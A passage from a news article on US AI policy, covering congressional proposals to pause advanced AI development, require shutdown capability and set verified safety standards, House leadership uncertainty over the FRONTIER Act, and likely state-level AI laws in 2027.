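Several members of Congress want stricter rules. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and will join the House in January, proposes independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that break them.

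The House has not decided who will lead this work. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their authority. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined AI package. By December 1, Trahan was still revising the FRONTIER Act.

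States may act before Congress does. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and many of their candidates had promised to address data centers and digital surveillance. If some of those states pass testing laws in 2027, developers will face more of the patchwork of state laws that supporters of preemption complain about, and will have a stronger reason to want a federal law.
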